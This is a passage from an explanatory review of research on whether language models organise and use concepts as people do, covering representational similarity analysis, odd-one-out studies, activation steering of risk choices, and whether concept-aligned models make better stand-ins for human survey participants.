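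Missing concepts are an even less likely explanation for Centaur's failure to switch when the better option changed, because Llama switched more convincingly and Centaur is Llama with a small number of added weights. A plausible explanation is that training on human choices made Centaur more likely to predict repeated choices. This helps it predict a person's next choice, but when it is given its own previous choices instead, it keeps repeating the same option. The 256 digits suggest that it lacks a limit on memory, and a model could have every human concept without such a limit.

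Successful transfer is also only partial evidence of shared concepts. GPT-4 predicted unpublished experiments well although nobody had shown that it organised the relevant concepts as people do, which counts against the strongest version of the concept-sharing view. But the answer-matching view also has a problem. It holds that researchers should trust a proxy on tasks similar to those where it has succeeded, and the moral scenarios show that changing one letter can be enough to take a model outside that range. Before running a study, a researcher can look for such changes by rewording some questions that people have already answered and putting the new versions to both people and the model.

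## Whether language models organise concepts as people do

A single answer rarely shows whether a model lacks a human concept or has it but fails to use it. Researchers can learn more by comparing how the model and people relate many concepts to one another.

Sucholutsky, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025), in *Getting aligned on representational alignment*, define representational alignment as how much the internal representations of two or more systems agree. The systems can be people, brains or neural networks. They give research on the subject three objectives: measuring how similar two systems are, bridging them by translating their representations into a shared space, and increasing the similarity by changing at least one of them. They list as an open problem whether bringing representations closer also brings behaviour closer.

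Most researchers who compare language models with people aim only to measure how closely the two match, and their results seem to conflict. Some find that models match people as closely as two people match each other, while others find that the best models fall far short. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what researchers asked and how they scored the answers.

### Ways to elicit concepts

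The simplest way to compare people's concepts with a model's is to have both rate words on a property, such as how easy a flower is to imagine. Psychologists have published human ratings for thousands of English words, so researchers often need to collect only the model's. Ratings of single words don't directly show how concepts relate, so researchers also ask how similar two words are. But people use rating scales differently, so one person's 6 may be another's 8.

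An odd-one-out task avoids the scale by asking participants which of three objects is least like the other two. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) describes a large collection of such judgments about 1,854 objects. The third object provides a context for comparing the other two. People might pair a tomato with milk if the third object is a table, since both are food. If the third object is wine, they might pair the milk with the wine instead.

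With 1,854 objects there are about a billion possible triplets, so researchers collect a sample and use it to place the objects on a map. One method gives each object a score of zero or more on several dimensions. The similarity *s* of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores, and the probability that people pair objects *i* and *j*, leaving out *k*, is

e^*s*(*i*,*j*) / (e^*s*(*i*,*j*) + e^*s*(*i*,*k*) + e^*s*(*j*,*k*))

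Suppose that a tomato scores 2 on the dimension "food" and 0 on "drink", milk and wine each score 1 on "food" and 2 on "drink", and a table scores 0 on both. The similarity of tomato and milk is 2 × 1 + 0 × 2 = 2, and each has a similarity of 0 to the table, so people should pair tomato with milk 79 percent of the time. If wine replaces the table, the similarity of milk and wine is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, and people should pair them 91 percent of the time. A computer searches for the scores that best predict people's choices. Researchers then look at the objects that score highest on each dimension and give it a name.

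Property listing gives respondents more freedom. Someone asked about art might list a painting, a feeling of awe, a concert and creativity. Researchers then sort the responses into categories, such as sensory experience and emotion, and count how often each category occurs.

### Comparing two sets of distances

Representational similarity analysis compares how two systems arrange the same concepts, even when their representations are of different kinds, such as brain activity and survey ratings. The researcher calculates the distance between every pair of concepts in each system, then correlates the two sets of distances. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) explain in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* that this captures how concepts relate across several properties, which comparing ratings one property at a time can miss. Pasta and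 roses may both get high ratings for smell, but pasta is more like noodles when taste and appearance are also considered.

Here is a made-up example with four concepts, in which 1 marks the closest pair and 6 the most distant.

| Pair | People's rank | Model's rank |
|---|---|---|
| Dog–wolf | 1 | 2 |
| Dog–cat | 2 | 1 |
| Wolf–cat | 3 | 3 |
| Dog–car | 4 | 4 |
| Wolf–car | 6 | 6 |
| Cat–car | 5 | 5 |

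With *d* as the difference between the two ranks for a pair and *n* as the number of pairs, the rank correlation is

1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1)) = 1 − (6 × 2) / (6 × 35) = 0.94

Despite this high score, the model reverses people's judgement of whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat, which may be the only comparison that matters in a study of how people think about pets. Most of the score comes from separating animals from cars. A model that treated the three animals as equally alike and equally unlike a car would still score 0.88.

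Differences in the distances between concepts can also exaggerate how much two systems differ. Dogs have bodies like wolves' but live with people as cats do. If people give more weight to the body and the model gives more weight to domestic life, they will disagree about whether a wolf or a cat is closer to a dog, even though both represent both facts. Researchers can sometimes correct for this by reweighting the model's dimensions. *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022) describes a similar correction for image-recognition networks. A simple transformation fitted to some human odd-one-out choices substantially improved the match with human choices on images left out of the fitting.

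### Everyday objects

The largest comparison found a good match between models and people. In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) collected 4.7 million triplet judgments from models on the same 1,854 objects. According to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), the models were GPT-3.5, which handles only text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also handles images.

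Du's team used these choices to derive maps with 66 dimensions. Some dimensions concerned meaning, such as being related to animals, and others concerned appearance, such as having a fine-grained pattern. Objects clustered on the maps much as they do in human judgments. The maps also corresponded strongly to activity in brain areas that respond selectively to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations share fundamental similarities with people's but are not identical to them. The dog and wolf example shows that models can share people's broad dimensions and still get particular comparisons wrong.

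*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (2025) used representations derived from language models to predict people's odd-one-out choices. The predictions fell short of the noise ceiling of 68 percent, which is how often people agree with one another. Random guessing would be right 33 percent of the time. The mismatch was clearest on dimensions that depend on appearance. But the participants had seen photographs, so some of their choices probably depended on details that the words did not provide.

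Even among everyday objects, some kinds match better than others. Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*, collected 35,000 triplet judgments from each of 77 openly available models, using 128 objects such as a lion, a banjo and a car. They fitted a map to each model's choices, then rotated, shifted and rescaled it to lie as close as possible to the human map. Their score is

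*R*² = 1 − (squared distance remaining between the maps) / (spread of the human map)

The score is 1 if the maps coincide and 0 if the model's map is no better than putting every object at the centre. Scores were higher for furniture and containers than for animals and food. They were also higher for concrete objects and typical members of a category, and lower for words with several meanings.

Other research has also found that language models capture typicality poorly. People count both robins and penguins as birds but consider the robin a better example. *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (Bollepally, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Chen Shani and colleagues, which found that language models form broad categories resembling people's but miss finer distinctions such as this one.

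Shani's team describes the problem as a trade-off between compression and meaning. Storing every bird as "bird" takes little space but loses the difference between a robin and a penguin. A model that did this could still pick the odd one out from a robin, a penguin and a hammer, but it would be a poor stand-in for people in a study of which birds come to mind first.

### The senses, the body and emotion

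People learn what a flower is partly by smelling and touching flowers, which a language model cannot do. Xu and colleagues tested how much this matters by having four models rate about 4,400 words. They compared the results with two published sets of human ratings, one from 829 people and the other from 3,500. The ratings covered seven general features (such as pleasantness and how concrete a word is), six senses, and actions with five parts of the body.

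The researchers correlated each model's ratings with those of individual people, then checked whether people's ratings correlated more strongly with one another than with the model's. The table shows the number of features for which they found no evidence of this difference.

| Features | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Gemini | PaLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General (7) | 7 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Senses (6) | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
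| Actions (5) | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

*Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the study, reports that GPT-4's ratings correlated with average human ratings at above 0.90 for pleasantness, but at 0.58 for how much people experience something through actions of the foot or leg. The published version suggests that people may rarely describe bodily movements in writing, or that learning about them may require having a body.

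Representational similarity analysis gave a slightly different result. For the two OpenAI models, the average correlation with individual people was about 0.4 for both general and sensory features, and about 0.2 for actions. For the two Google models, it was about 0.3 for general features and below 0.1 for both sensory features and actions. All four models therefore matched people poorly on actions, but only the Google models did much worse on sensory features than on general ones.

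Hagihara and Miyazawa (2026), in *How well do large language models mirror human cognition of word concepts?*, tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and two versions of Llama 3.1 on 695 words that children learn early. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at more than 0.82 on how concrete a word is, how easily people can imagine it and how easily the body can interact with the thing it names. The models did poorly on iconicity, which is how much a word sounds like its meaning, as "zigzag" does. The human raters had said the words aloud before judging them. The models also gave almost all function words low ratings for concreteness, whereas people rated "in" as more concrete than "of".

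The two studies seem to contradict each other on arousal, meaning how exciting or calming a word is. Hagihara and Miyazawa found correlations below 0.45, while Xu and colleagues found that all four models matched individuals at least as well as people matched one another. A likely reason is that people disagree about arousal. If two people's ratings correlate at only 0.2, a model that correlates with each of them at 0.3 beats the human benchmark but still predicts neither person's ratings well. The studies also used different words and different human ratings, so this may not be the whole explanation.

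A model that rates the pleasantness of words well may not capture emotional meaning in general. In *Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations*, Hong, Shao and Feng (2026) had 20 people and five models, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1, rate 766 Mandarin words from spoken stories. They also recorded brain activity in a storyteller and 22 listeners. Human and model ratings both helped explain how closely the listeners' activity followed the storyteller's, beyond what the sounds of speech explained. Their overall predictions were similar, but the ratings were organised differently, with the largest differences in emotion, social meaning and whether something is alive.

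### Rating a property and bringing it to mind

Models do much better when the question names a property than when they have to think of one. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) showed this with 21 models and abstract words such as "justice". In one experiment, the models listed properties, situations or associations for 293 words. The researchers sorted the responses into four categories: sensory and motor experience, internal states and emotion, social content, and verbal association. For each category, they correlated how often a model mentioned it for each word with how often people did, then averaged the four correlations.

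The best model scored 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Three leading models of early 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored between 0.26 and 0.30. They produced too many verbal associations and too few feelings. In a second experiment with different words and categories, the best model scored 0.37, compared with 0.92 between people. Models from different companies resembled one another much more than they resembled people, which is another reason not to treat agreement among models as confirmation.

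The models then rated 751 nouns on 14 properties named in the prompt, including colour, emotion and morality. The best model scored 0.76, close to the human ceiling of about 0.87. On the 93 words that appeared in both tasks, models reached 78 percent of the human ceiling when rating and 32 percent when listing, so the difference between the tasks was not due to the words.

The listing scores may make the models seem somewhat less human-like than they are. In the first experiment, the human lists were for German words, and the models received English translations. But the gap was almost the same in the second experiment, which involved no translation. The ceilings also measure agreement between groups, and one person's list would match a group's much less closely. A model that falls short of the ceilings therefore isn't necessarily stranger than any individual. A silicon sample is supposed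 to reproduce the group, though, so the group ceiling is still the right standard for it.

Another possible weakness is that a language model sorted the responses into categories. Two of the researchers independently sorted some of the responses and agreed only 69 percent of the time. But using the researchers' labels instead of the model's changed the scores by an average of 0.014, far too little to explain the gap.

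How earlier models appeared to organise concepts also depended on the task. *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (2023) used property lists and triplet judgments to infer how people and models organise the same 30 items. The two methods gave consistent results for people but not for models. A model that matches people's triplet judgments may therefore still describe the same concepts differently from people.

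### Ratings that agree more than their structure

Some studies find that models match people's ratings well but match the structure those ratings imply less closely. Bollepally and colleagues studied sarcasm, jokes, idioms and slang such as "This food is gas". They asked 211 students and four models up to 40 questions about each of 240 sentences, including whether it was sarcastic or concerning. They compared the students' and models' average ratings for each type of sentence, then used representational similarity analysis to compare the distances between individual sentences. A second prompt gave the models stricter instructions on answer format.

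| Model | Ratings, first prompt | Structure, first prompt | Ratings, second prompt | Structure, second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.74 | 0.63 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.68 | 0.61 | 0.71 | 0.65 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.68 | 0.49 | 0.69 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.31 | 0.49 | 0.30 | 0.19 |

Structure matched less well than ratings in every case except Llama with the first prompt. Part of this difference probably comes from the method, since averaging over many sentences cancels out errors about particular sentences, while comparing individual sentences does not. But the structures of the ratings from two halves of the human sample correlated at about 0.75 or higher, so averaging is unlikely to account for all of the models' shortfall.

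A model's ratings can closely match people's and still give the wrong relationship with another variable. Children tend to learn words associated with babies earlier than other words. Hagihara and Miyazawa found that the age at which children learn a word had a correlation of −0.29 with people's ratings of how closely the word relates to babies, and −0.52 with GPT-4o's ratings. A researcher relying on GPT-4o would conclude that this feature predicts early learning much better than the human data suggest. Hagihara and Miyazawa suggest that noise in the human ratings may instead hide part of the true relationship.

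### Which models come closest

Among the 77 models that Studdiford and colleagues compared, the strongest predictor of alignment was whether developers had trained the model to follow instructions. Models with wider internal layers and models that could process longer texts also scored higher. Larger models tended to score higher too, but total size did not help predict alignment once the researchers accounted for the other differences. The same broad pattern appeared with 213 emotion words.

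Models that scored higher on a demanding reasoning test tended to match people more closely (a correlation of 0.74), but some openly available models with much lower scores matched people better than GPT-5.4 did. FastText, an older and far smaller system that gives each word one fixed list of numbers, also did notably well. This suggests that, for everyday objects, a fairly simple record of how people use words captures much of the human pattern.

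It is less clear that training on instructions makes a model's concepts more human-like. The task was to name which of two items was more similar to a third, and to give only that name. A model without such training may respond erratically, which would make its map inaccurate even if its internal representations were good. Preference training also improved the match in a few model families whose developers had released versions from different stages of training.

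Chlapanis and colleagues found the opposite pattern in property listing, where models without this later training were moderately closer to people. Those models needed examples in the prompt to do the task, so the comparison is imperfect. Still, the result fits Aher and colleagues' suspicion that preference training makes some answers less human.

The evidence on image training is mixed too. Xinhua (2025), the Chinese news agency, reports that models that handle images matched human choices better in the study by Du and colleagues. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5 was largest for features associated with vision. How strongly a feature was associated with vision explained about 70 percent of the variation in improvement between features for the OpenAI models, and 26 percent for the Google ones. In the comparison of 77 models, however, training on images made no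 difference when considered alone and predicted slightly worse alignment after controlling for other factors. Few of those models were trained on images, and GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways that OpenAI has not disclosed. A convincing test would train the same model with and without images.

Larger models rate named properties more like people do, according to both Chlapanis and colleagues and Hong and colleagues. Size did not help with listing properties, and its effect on figurative language was inconsistent. Across three Gemma models, each larger and from a later generation than the last, the match in structure for emotional sentences fell from 0.70 to 0.31, although the newest model was better at sarcasm and slang.

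Training models on human ratings may improve their performance. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* cites a study in which fine-tuning models on some of the human sensory and motor ratings improved it substantially. Hagihara and Miyazawa gave models 10 to 50 percent of the human ratings as a guide to the rest, without fine-tuning, and saw no clear improvement.

### Alignment read from activations

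Nearly all these results come from models' answers, including the representational similarity analyses by Xu's and Bollepally's teams, which measured distances between ratings. Such results show how a model's answers relate to one another, but not how the model represents the words internally.

Studdiford and colleagues chose to work with answers because researchers have no general way of finding which parts of different models hold their knowledge of concepts, and because giving people and models the same test makes the comparison fairer. But an answer depends on how a model handles the prompt and chooses its words, as well as on how it represents the concept.

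*Analyze the Neurons, not the Embeddings* used a steering method, which changes a model's activations, to find the neurons responsible for concepts such as "cat". The researchers then compared the patterns of activity for different concepts with human representations inferred from behaviour. The patterns matched people's representations as closely as those representations matched one another. Word and sentence embeddings, the lists of numbers that most earlier studies had used to represent meaning, matched people significantly less well.

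Conclusions about a model's concepts can therefore depend on which of its internal numbers researchers examine. Researchers who try many sets of these numbers need to confirm the best match on new material, as they do when they try many prompts.

Chlapanis and colleagues also looked for signs that models contain information that doesn't appear in their answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations into features that are easier to interpret, on two Gemma 3 models with 4 and 12 billion parameters. For most of the properties people had rated, the best feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with the human ratings. Some features tracked human ratings better than the models' stated ratings did, including on sensory properties.

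This suggests that poor answers about the senses do not always mean that the model lacks the information. But the researchers picked the best of many features, some of which also responded to unrelated words, and both models came from the same family. Correlation also cannot show that a model uses a feature when it answers. Researchers can test that only by changing the feature.

### Studies that suit the models' strengths

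Language models match people most closely on broad categories of everyday objects and on average ratings of a few general properties. A psychologist choosing pleasant and unpleasant words for a memory experiment could reasonably use a model to list words that are equally concrete. A retailer could use one to suggest which products belong in the same aisle. Both need only a rough ordering or grouping, so a few misplaced items would do little harm.

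The evidence is much weaker for questions about how a shampoo smells or whether a tool feels comfortable in the hand. Studies of teenagers' slang or of small differences between similar products also depend on distinctions that models often miss. Interviews that ask people what comes to mind when they think of justice rely on the kind of open response that even leading models did badly on.

Most surveys and social experiments are about abstract ideas such as trust, risk and fairness, but the strongest evidence that models organise concepts as people do concerns objects such as lions and banjos. For abstract ideas, closed questions that name the relevant property are safer than open ones, since models rated named properties fairly well. Even so, a model that can rate how strongly "justice" relates to morality may not be able to judge whether a particular criminal sentence is just.

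A researcher can check the concepts a study needs without mapping thousands of others. Ten concepts make only 120 triplets, fewer than the 200 judgments each participant made in the 2023 study of 30 items. Twenty people could each judge all 120, and the researcher could see whether the model agrees with them on the comparisons that matter to the study, such as whether a dog is more like a wolf or a cat.

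## Whether human-like representations drive a model's answers

A language model can organise concepts much as people do without using that organisation to answer a survey question. It is trained to predict all kinds of text, so when it processes a prompt it computes many things that are irrelevant to the answer a researcher wants.

Suppose a prompt describes someone who has lost money, and a network computes two numbers from it. One is *c*, which is 1 if the loss is final and 0 if the person might still win the money back. The other is *a*, the amount lost in francs. The network then generates a wager by the rule

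wager = 50 + 0.2 × *a*

A researcher could read *c* from the activations without error, and the network might need it to continue a story about the loss, but changing *c* would not change the wager. If the prompts about final losses also mentioned larger sums, *c* would still correlate with the wager.

Evidence that a model uses a concept therefore comes at three levels:

1. The model's answers change when the researcher changes the condition, such as from an open loss to a final one.
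2. The researcher can read the condition from the model's activations.
3. Altering that part of the activations changes the answers.

### Paper losses and realized losses

In *Representation Without Control*, Walsh and Barkett (2026) tested all three levels on the realization effect, the economist Alex Imas's finding that people take more risk after a paper loss, when a gamble might still recover the money, and less once the loss is realized. An investor whose shares have fallen by 100 francs has a paper loss until she sells, which realizes it.

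At the first level, Walsh and Barkett had 25 models choose a wager from 1 to 1,000 Swiss francs and a level of risk from 1 to 5. The models' pooled answers changed with the condition, but not in the way people's do. For example, larger realized losses led to higher wagers, whereas realized losses make people more cautious. The comparison with people is somewhat indirect, because the main analysis compared realized losses with a small realized loss and paper losses with breaking even, not a paper loss with a realized loss of the same size.

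For the second level, they recorded activations in Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, at layer 18 of the series of layers through which the network processes text. They used 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the outcome was realized:

direction = average activation for realized outcomes − average activation for paper outcomes

They then checked how far new prompts lay along this direction. The realized prompt lay further along it in 91 percent of new pairs and in 81 percent of the pairs that asked for a risky choice, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing.

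At the third level, they steered the model by adding a multiple of the direction to its activations as it answered. Positive multiples pushed the model towards "realized" and negative ones towards "paper".

| Steering strength | Change in average wager (francs) | Change in average risk level |
|---|---|---|
| −50 | +11.80 | +0.094 |
| +50 | +7.24 | +0.013 |
| +75 | +8.21 | −0.025 |
| +100 | +15.24 | −0.050 |
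| +150 | +12.80 | −0.080 |

If Gemma used this information as people do, pushing towards "realized" would lower wagers after a loss and pushing towards "paper" would raise them. Instead, the average wager rose slightly with either push, and the median change was zero at every strength. The risk levels moved in the human direction, but by less than 0.2 points on a five-point scale, and Walsh and Barkett give no margins of error.

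The researchers also found the kind of misleading correlation that the made-up network could produce. Wagers rose by 84 francs for each standard deviation that a prompt lay further along the direction. After the researchers accounted for the topic, the amount of money and other differences between prompts, the increase fell to 5 francs, which was indistinguishable from zero.

A failure to steer wagers would be stronger evidence if the same method could steer an answer it clearly should affect. As a positive control, Walsh and Barkett had Gemma label each scenario as realized or paper. It chose "realized" 14.0 percent of the time without steering, 19.8 percent with strong steering towards "realized" and 12.0 percent with equally strong steering towards "paper". Its accuracy stayed close to chance throughout. The check also used a slightly different steering direction from the wager test, and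 some of its prompts contained the instructions twice.

The intervention may therefore have been too weak, or in the wrong place, to change much. Walsh and Barkett reply that even weak pushes in opposite directions should have had opposite effects. But if the pushes were weak enough, the measured changes would be only noise, which need not reverse when the push does. Walsh and Barkett also tested only one small model, one layer and one effect, and the models had not reproduced the human pattern to begin with. Their study shows that a concept that can be read from a model may have no detectable influence on its answers, but it cannot show whether concepts drive the answers of a model that does match people.

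### Steering that does change answers

Zhu, Yan and Griffiths (2025) steered Gemma 2 9B's risky choices, but only after changing how they found the direction. In *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models*, they first tried a contrast like Walsh and Barkett's, subtracting the model's activations for words such as "safety" and "guarantee" from those for words such as "danger" and "gamble". Adding this direction barely changed the model's choices between gambles.

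They then had the model make 3,000 choices between gambles that paid $0, $50 or $100 with varying probabilities. They used these choices to estimate how much the model favoured each gamble, then fitted a regression that predicted these preferences from its activations. Steering with the regression's coefficients made the model more or less willing to take risks, such as choosing an 80 percent chance of $4,000 over a certain $3,000. The researchers reported the result on the same four gambles they had used to pick the best layer, so the effect would probably be smaller on new gambles. Steering also changed how risky the model rated 150 activities, including bungee jumping and cheating on an exam.

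Walsh and Barkett's null result could thus come from a poorly chosen direction. But a direction fitted to a model's own choices will pick up whatever influences those choices, whether or not it resembles a human concept of risk. Gemma's preferences did not fit prospect theory, an influential account of how people choose between gambles. Whether a representation controls a model's answers and whether it is human-like are therefore separate questions.

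Sun and Zhang (2026), in *Persona Vectors in Games*, steered models along directions for altruism and forgiveness, which changed the models' choices in strategic games. The reasons the models gave also changed, but not always in the same way as their choices, so a model's explanation of its answer is weak evidence about what produced it.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, used model activations to identify with 97.8 percent accuracy whether a prompt encouraged or discouraged a biased way of thinking. Steering reduced biased answers by 26 to 32 percent, although in one model it also cut performance on other tasks by up to 19 percentage points. The steering result is stronger evidence than the classification accuracy, because the two kinds of prompt contained different advice. For instance, one included the advice that past examples are often reliable, and the other that they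 are not. A classifier could succeed by detecting this advice without detecting any bias in how the model reasons.

### Testing use without opening the model

Researchers cannot steer most commercial models, because the developers do not give them access to the activations. They can still check whether a model's answers follow the pattern that a human way of thinking predicts. Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov (2026), in *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?*, did this with shopping. On the theory they tested, a person buys the fancy jam over the ordinary one if

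α_Q × (difference in quality) > α_P × (difference in price)

The weights α_Q and α_P depend on how the shopper sees the purchase. Shoppers give more weight to quality when buying a treat and to price when replacing an empty jar.

All 12 models chose the expensive product more often when the prompt suggested a treat than when it suggested a routine purchase, on average more than twice as often. For ten of the models, the researchers could also estimate how strongly choices responded to price and quality. Only 26 percent of the combinations of model and prompt type showed both predicted changes, less sensitivity to price and more sensitivity to quality. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, 25 percent would have shown both.

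A model could produce the right shift in choices by favouring the expensive product whenever the prompt mentions a treat. Such a model would correctly predict whether treats sell better, but it might not correctly predict how far a shop could raise the price of a treat before customers stopped buying it. Sun and colleagues took the human pattern from theory and earlier experiments and did not give their questions to people, so some of the mismatch could come from the questions.

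Asking a model to define a concept is a much weaker test. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. But after a correct definition, they misclassified about 28 percent of examples, compared with 50 percent for random guessing. They also failed 40 percent of the time when producing an example and 40 percent of the time when editing one. In one case, GPT-4o explained an ABAB rhyme scheme, wrote lines that did not follow it and then correctly judged that they did not rhyme.

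Mancoridis and colleagues explain that tests designed for people work because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways, so an examiner can choose a few questions that only someone who understands the concept will get right. The same questions are a good test of a model only if models misunderstand concepts in the same ways people do. Otherwise, a model can pass and still misapply the concept in ways no person would. The researchers call this a potemkin, after the sham villages of legend.

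The study does not measure how often people make such mistakes. The researchers gave examples that a person who understood the concept would be unlikely to get wrong. But the psychology questions used Reddit posts labelled by experts, and ordinary people might disagree with some of those labels. The models are also old, and newer ones may apply concepts much more reliably. Even among the models tested, inconsistency between a model's examples and its later judgments of them ranged from 0.64 for GPT-4o to 0.03 for o3-mini, on a scale where 0 is perfect consistency and 1 is chance.

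When a model stands in for human participants, applying a concept as they do matters more than being able to define it. Most people who fall for the sunk cost fallacy could not define it. A model that can define it perfectly may be a poor stand-in if it never answers that it would finish a bad meal because it had already paid.

### Why a good fit does not identify the right model

Researchers often compare several models and conclude that the one that best predicts human judgments has the most human-like representations of concepts. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (Avitan and Golan, NeurIPS 2025) tested this inference in cases where the right answer was known.

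Researchers compared 20 image-recognition networks using 4.5 million human odd-one-out judgments about photographs of objects. For each network, they fitted a transformation that stretched and mixed its internal dimensions to best match the human choices. They then used one network to generate artificial choices, with as much randomness as people show. They refitted all 20 networks to those choices and checked whether the network that generated the choices predicted them best.

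Even with 4.2 million artificial choices, the comparison picked the network that had generated them less than 80 percent of the time. With 100,000, which is more than most experiments collect, the figure was below 50 percent. Guessing would be right 5 percent of the time, so the comparison was informative. But its errors were systematic, and it repeatedly picked one network for data that others had generated.

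This was largely because the fitted transformation made the networks more alike. Less fitting made them easier to tell apart but worse at predicting human choices. The correction described earlier, in which researchers reweight a model's dimensions before comparing it with people, therefore makes models harder to distinguish. The exact percentages depend on the 20 networks and the task. The problem is worse with real data because none of the candidates is the human mind, so the top-scoring model is at best the least wrong of those tested.

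Brain recordings seem to avoid this problem, since they measure something closer to how people reach an answer. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur's activations predicted people's brain activity during repeated choices better than conventional psychological models did. Schlegelmilch and Dome reanalysed the same recordings with RoBERTa, a much smaller and older language model. They gave it no information about the task except sentences such as "This is trial 1". Its predictions for randomly withheld trials had a median correlation of about 0.6 with the recorded activity.

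The trial number predicted activity because neighbouring trials had similar activity, so the regression could interpolate. When it had to extrapolate, the correlation fell to zero. Centaur's fit may have the same cause, though this result does not prove it. Centaur's prompts include the history of the session and grow longer with each trial, so its activations could also reveal how far the session has progressed. To show that the activations capture how people make choices, researchers would have to use them to predict activity better than trial number alone does.

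*Do Language Models Align with Brains?* (Jia, 2026) applied controls of this kind to recordings of people listening to speech or watching films. One control shifted the models' activations in time so that they no longer matched the words people were hearing, and another replaced them with random numbers. The models' activations predicted brain activity better than a simple baseline in 196 of 414 comparisons, but they did not beat both the baseline and the best control in any of them. None of the 146 final comparisons passed any of the study's main tests, which also examined whether the models reproduced patterns found between brains.

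The method can detect a real match, since in one dataset brain activity from one recording session passed the test of shared patterns when compared with another session. But in a second dataset even comparisons between people failed, so a model's failure there means little. Only 35 of the 414 comparisons had a positive correlation with brain activity to begin with. Jia's results therefore show why studies that predict brain activity well need strong controls, but they do not refute those studies.

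### Training models towards human judgments

A better test of whether representations matter is to make them more human-like and see what else changes. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024) did this with image-recognition networks in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*. They fitted one network to human odd-one-out judgments, used it to generate many more judgments about other photographs, and trained several other networks on the generated judgments.

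Before this training, some networks placed lizards near plants with similar colours and textures. Afterwards, lizards were closer to other animals. On new odd-one-out questions that involved broad categories, the networks' rate of agreement with the majority of people rose from 36–57 percent to 66–69 percent. Individual people agreed with one another 62 percent of the time. The improvement was smaller for fine distinctions within a category.

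Odd-one-out choices are a weak test of whether the change affected behaviour, because the researchers calculated each network's choice directly from the distances between its representations. Other changes are more informative. On the broad questions, the networks' uncertainty correlated more strongly with how long people took to answer, at about 0.5, up from less than 0.2. When the networks learned new categories from one labelled photograph each, accuracy improved in 32 of 40 tests. They also made fewer mistakes on photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

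This is good evidence that human-like representations can help a network handle new cases, as the concept-sharing view predicts. But sorting photographs is very different from answering a survey. A language model must also turn its representations into a written answer, and it may not use the concept in that step.

Zhang, Jurafsky and Shani (2026), in *Learning Concepts, Not Tokens*, tried something similar with language models. Ordinary training rewards only the word that the author happened to use. In "this sticker can be placed here", a model gets no credit for predicting "attached" or "positioned". The new method rewards the total probability of all the words that would fit:

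loss = −ln(sum of the probabilities of the acceptable words)

If a model gives "placed" and "attached" 20 percent each and "positioned" 10 percent, its loss is −ln(0.5) = 0.69, compared with −ln(0.2) = 1.61 under ordinary training.

The team trained nine models with 1 to 8 billion parameters this way. The similarity between the models' representations of two sentences then matched people's similarity ratings more closely, and the models answered more questions about science and general knowledge correctly. Models trained with random words instead of synonyms did worse, as did models that simply saw more text containing the synonyms, so the improvement seems to come from grouping words by meaning.

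The models did no better on questions about everyday situations. That is discouraging for using models as stand-ins for participants, since predicting how people respond to a situation seems more like answering those questions than taking a science test. A set of interchangeable words is also a narrow version of a concept. It may teach a model that "blame" and "fault" are close in meaning, but not that people blame a careless driver less than a malicious one. Zhang and colleagues did not report testing their models as stand-ins.

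### Whether aligned models make better proxies

If shared concepts make a proxy's answers more accurate, models whose concepts are closer to people's should simulate people better. No published study appears to have tested this across models.

Two studies each cover half of the question. Studdiford and colleagues found that models with more human-like representations of everyday objects scored higher on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with a correlation of 0.71. *SimBench* (2025), a collection of tests of how well models simulate human behaviour, found a correlation of 0.94 between simulation accuracy and scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but across only eight models.

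Concept alignment and simulation accuracy therefore both seem to rise with general ability, so a correlation between them is hard to interpret. Suppose that both correlations held in the same set of models and that the two versions of the test measured the same ability. Alignment and simulation accuracy would then correlate at 0.71 × 0.94 = 0.67 even if alignment did not help predict accuracy once ability was known. A researcher might mistake that correlation for evidence that human-like concepts make models better proxies.

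A useful study would have to compare models of similar ability, or adjust for ability statistically. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a remaining correlation of 0.3, it would need about 85 models, and more if many came from the same families. It should also measure the concepts that the simulated study depends on, not just those of everyday objects. The human answers should be new, so that the models can't have seen them in training, and some questions should be ones where people's concepts and simpler cues lead to different answers.

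An experiment could answer the question with fewer models. Researchers could train one copy of a model on people's judgments of which risks are alike and another on the same judgments shuffled, then have both predict new survey answers about risk. If only the first copy improved, the researchers could use steering to check whether the changed representations caused the improvement.

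## Differences between people's concepts, and whose the model should share

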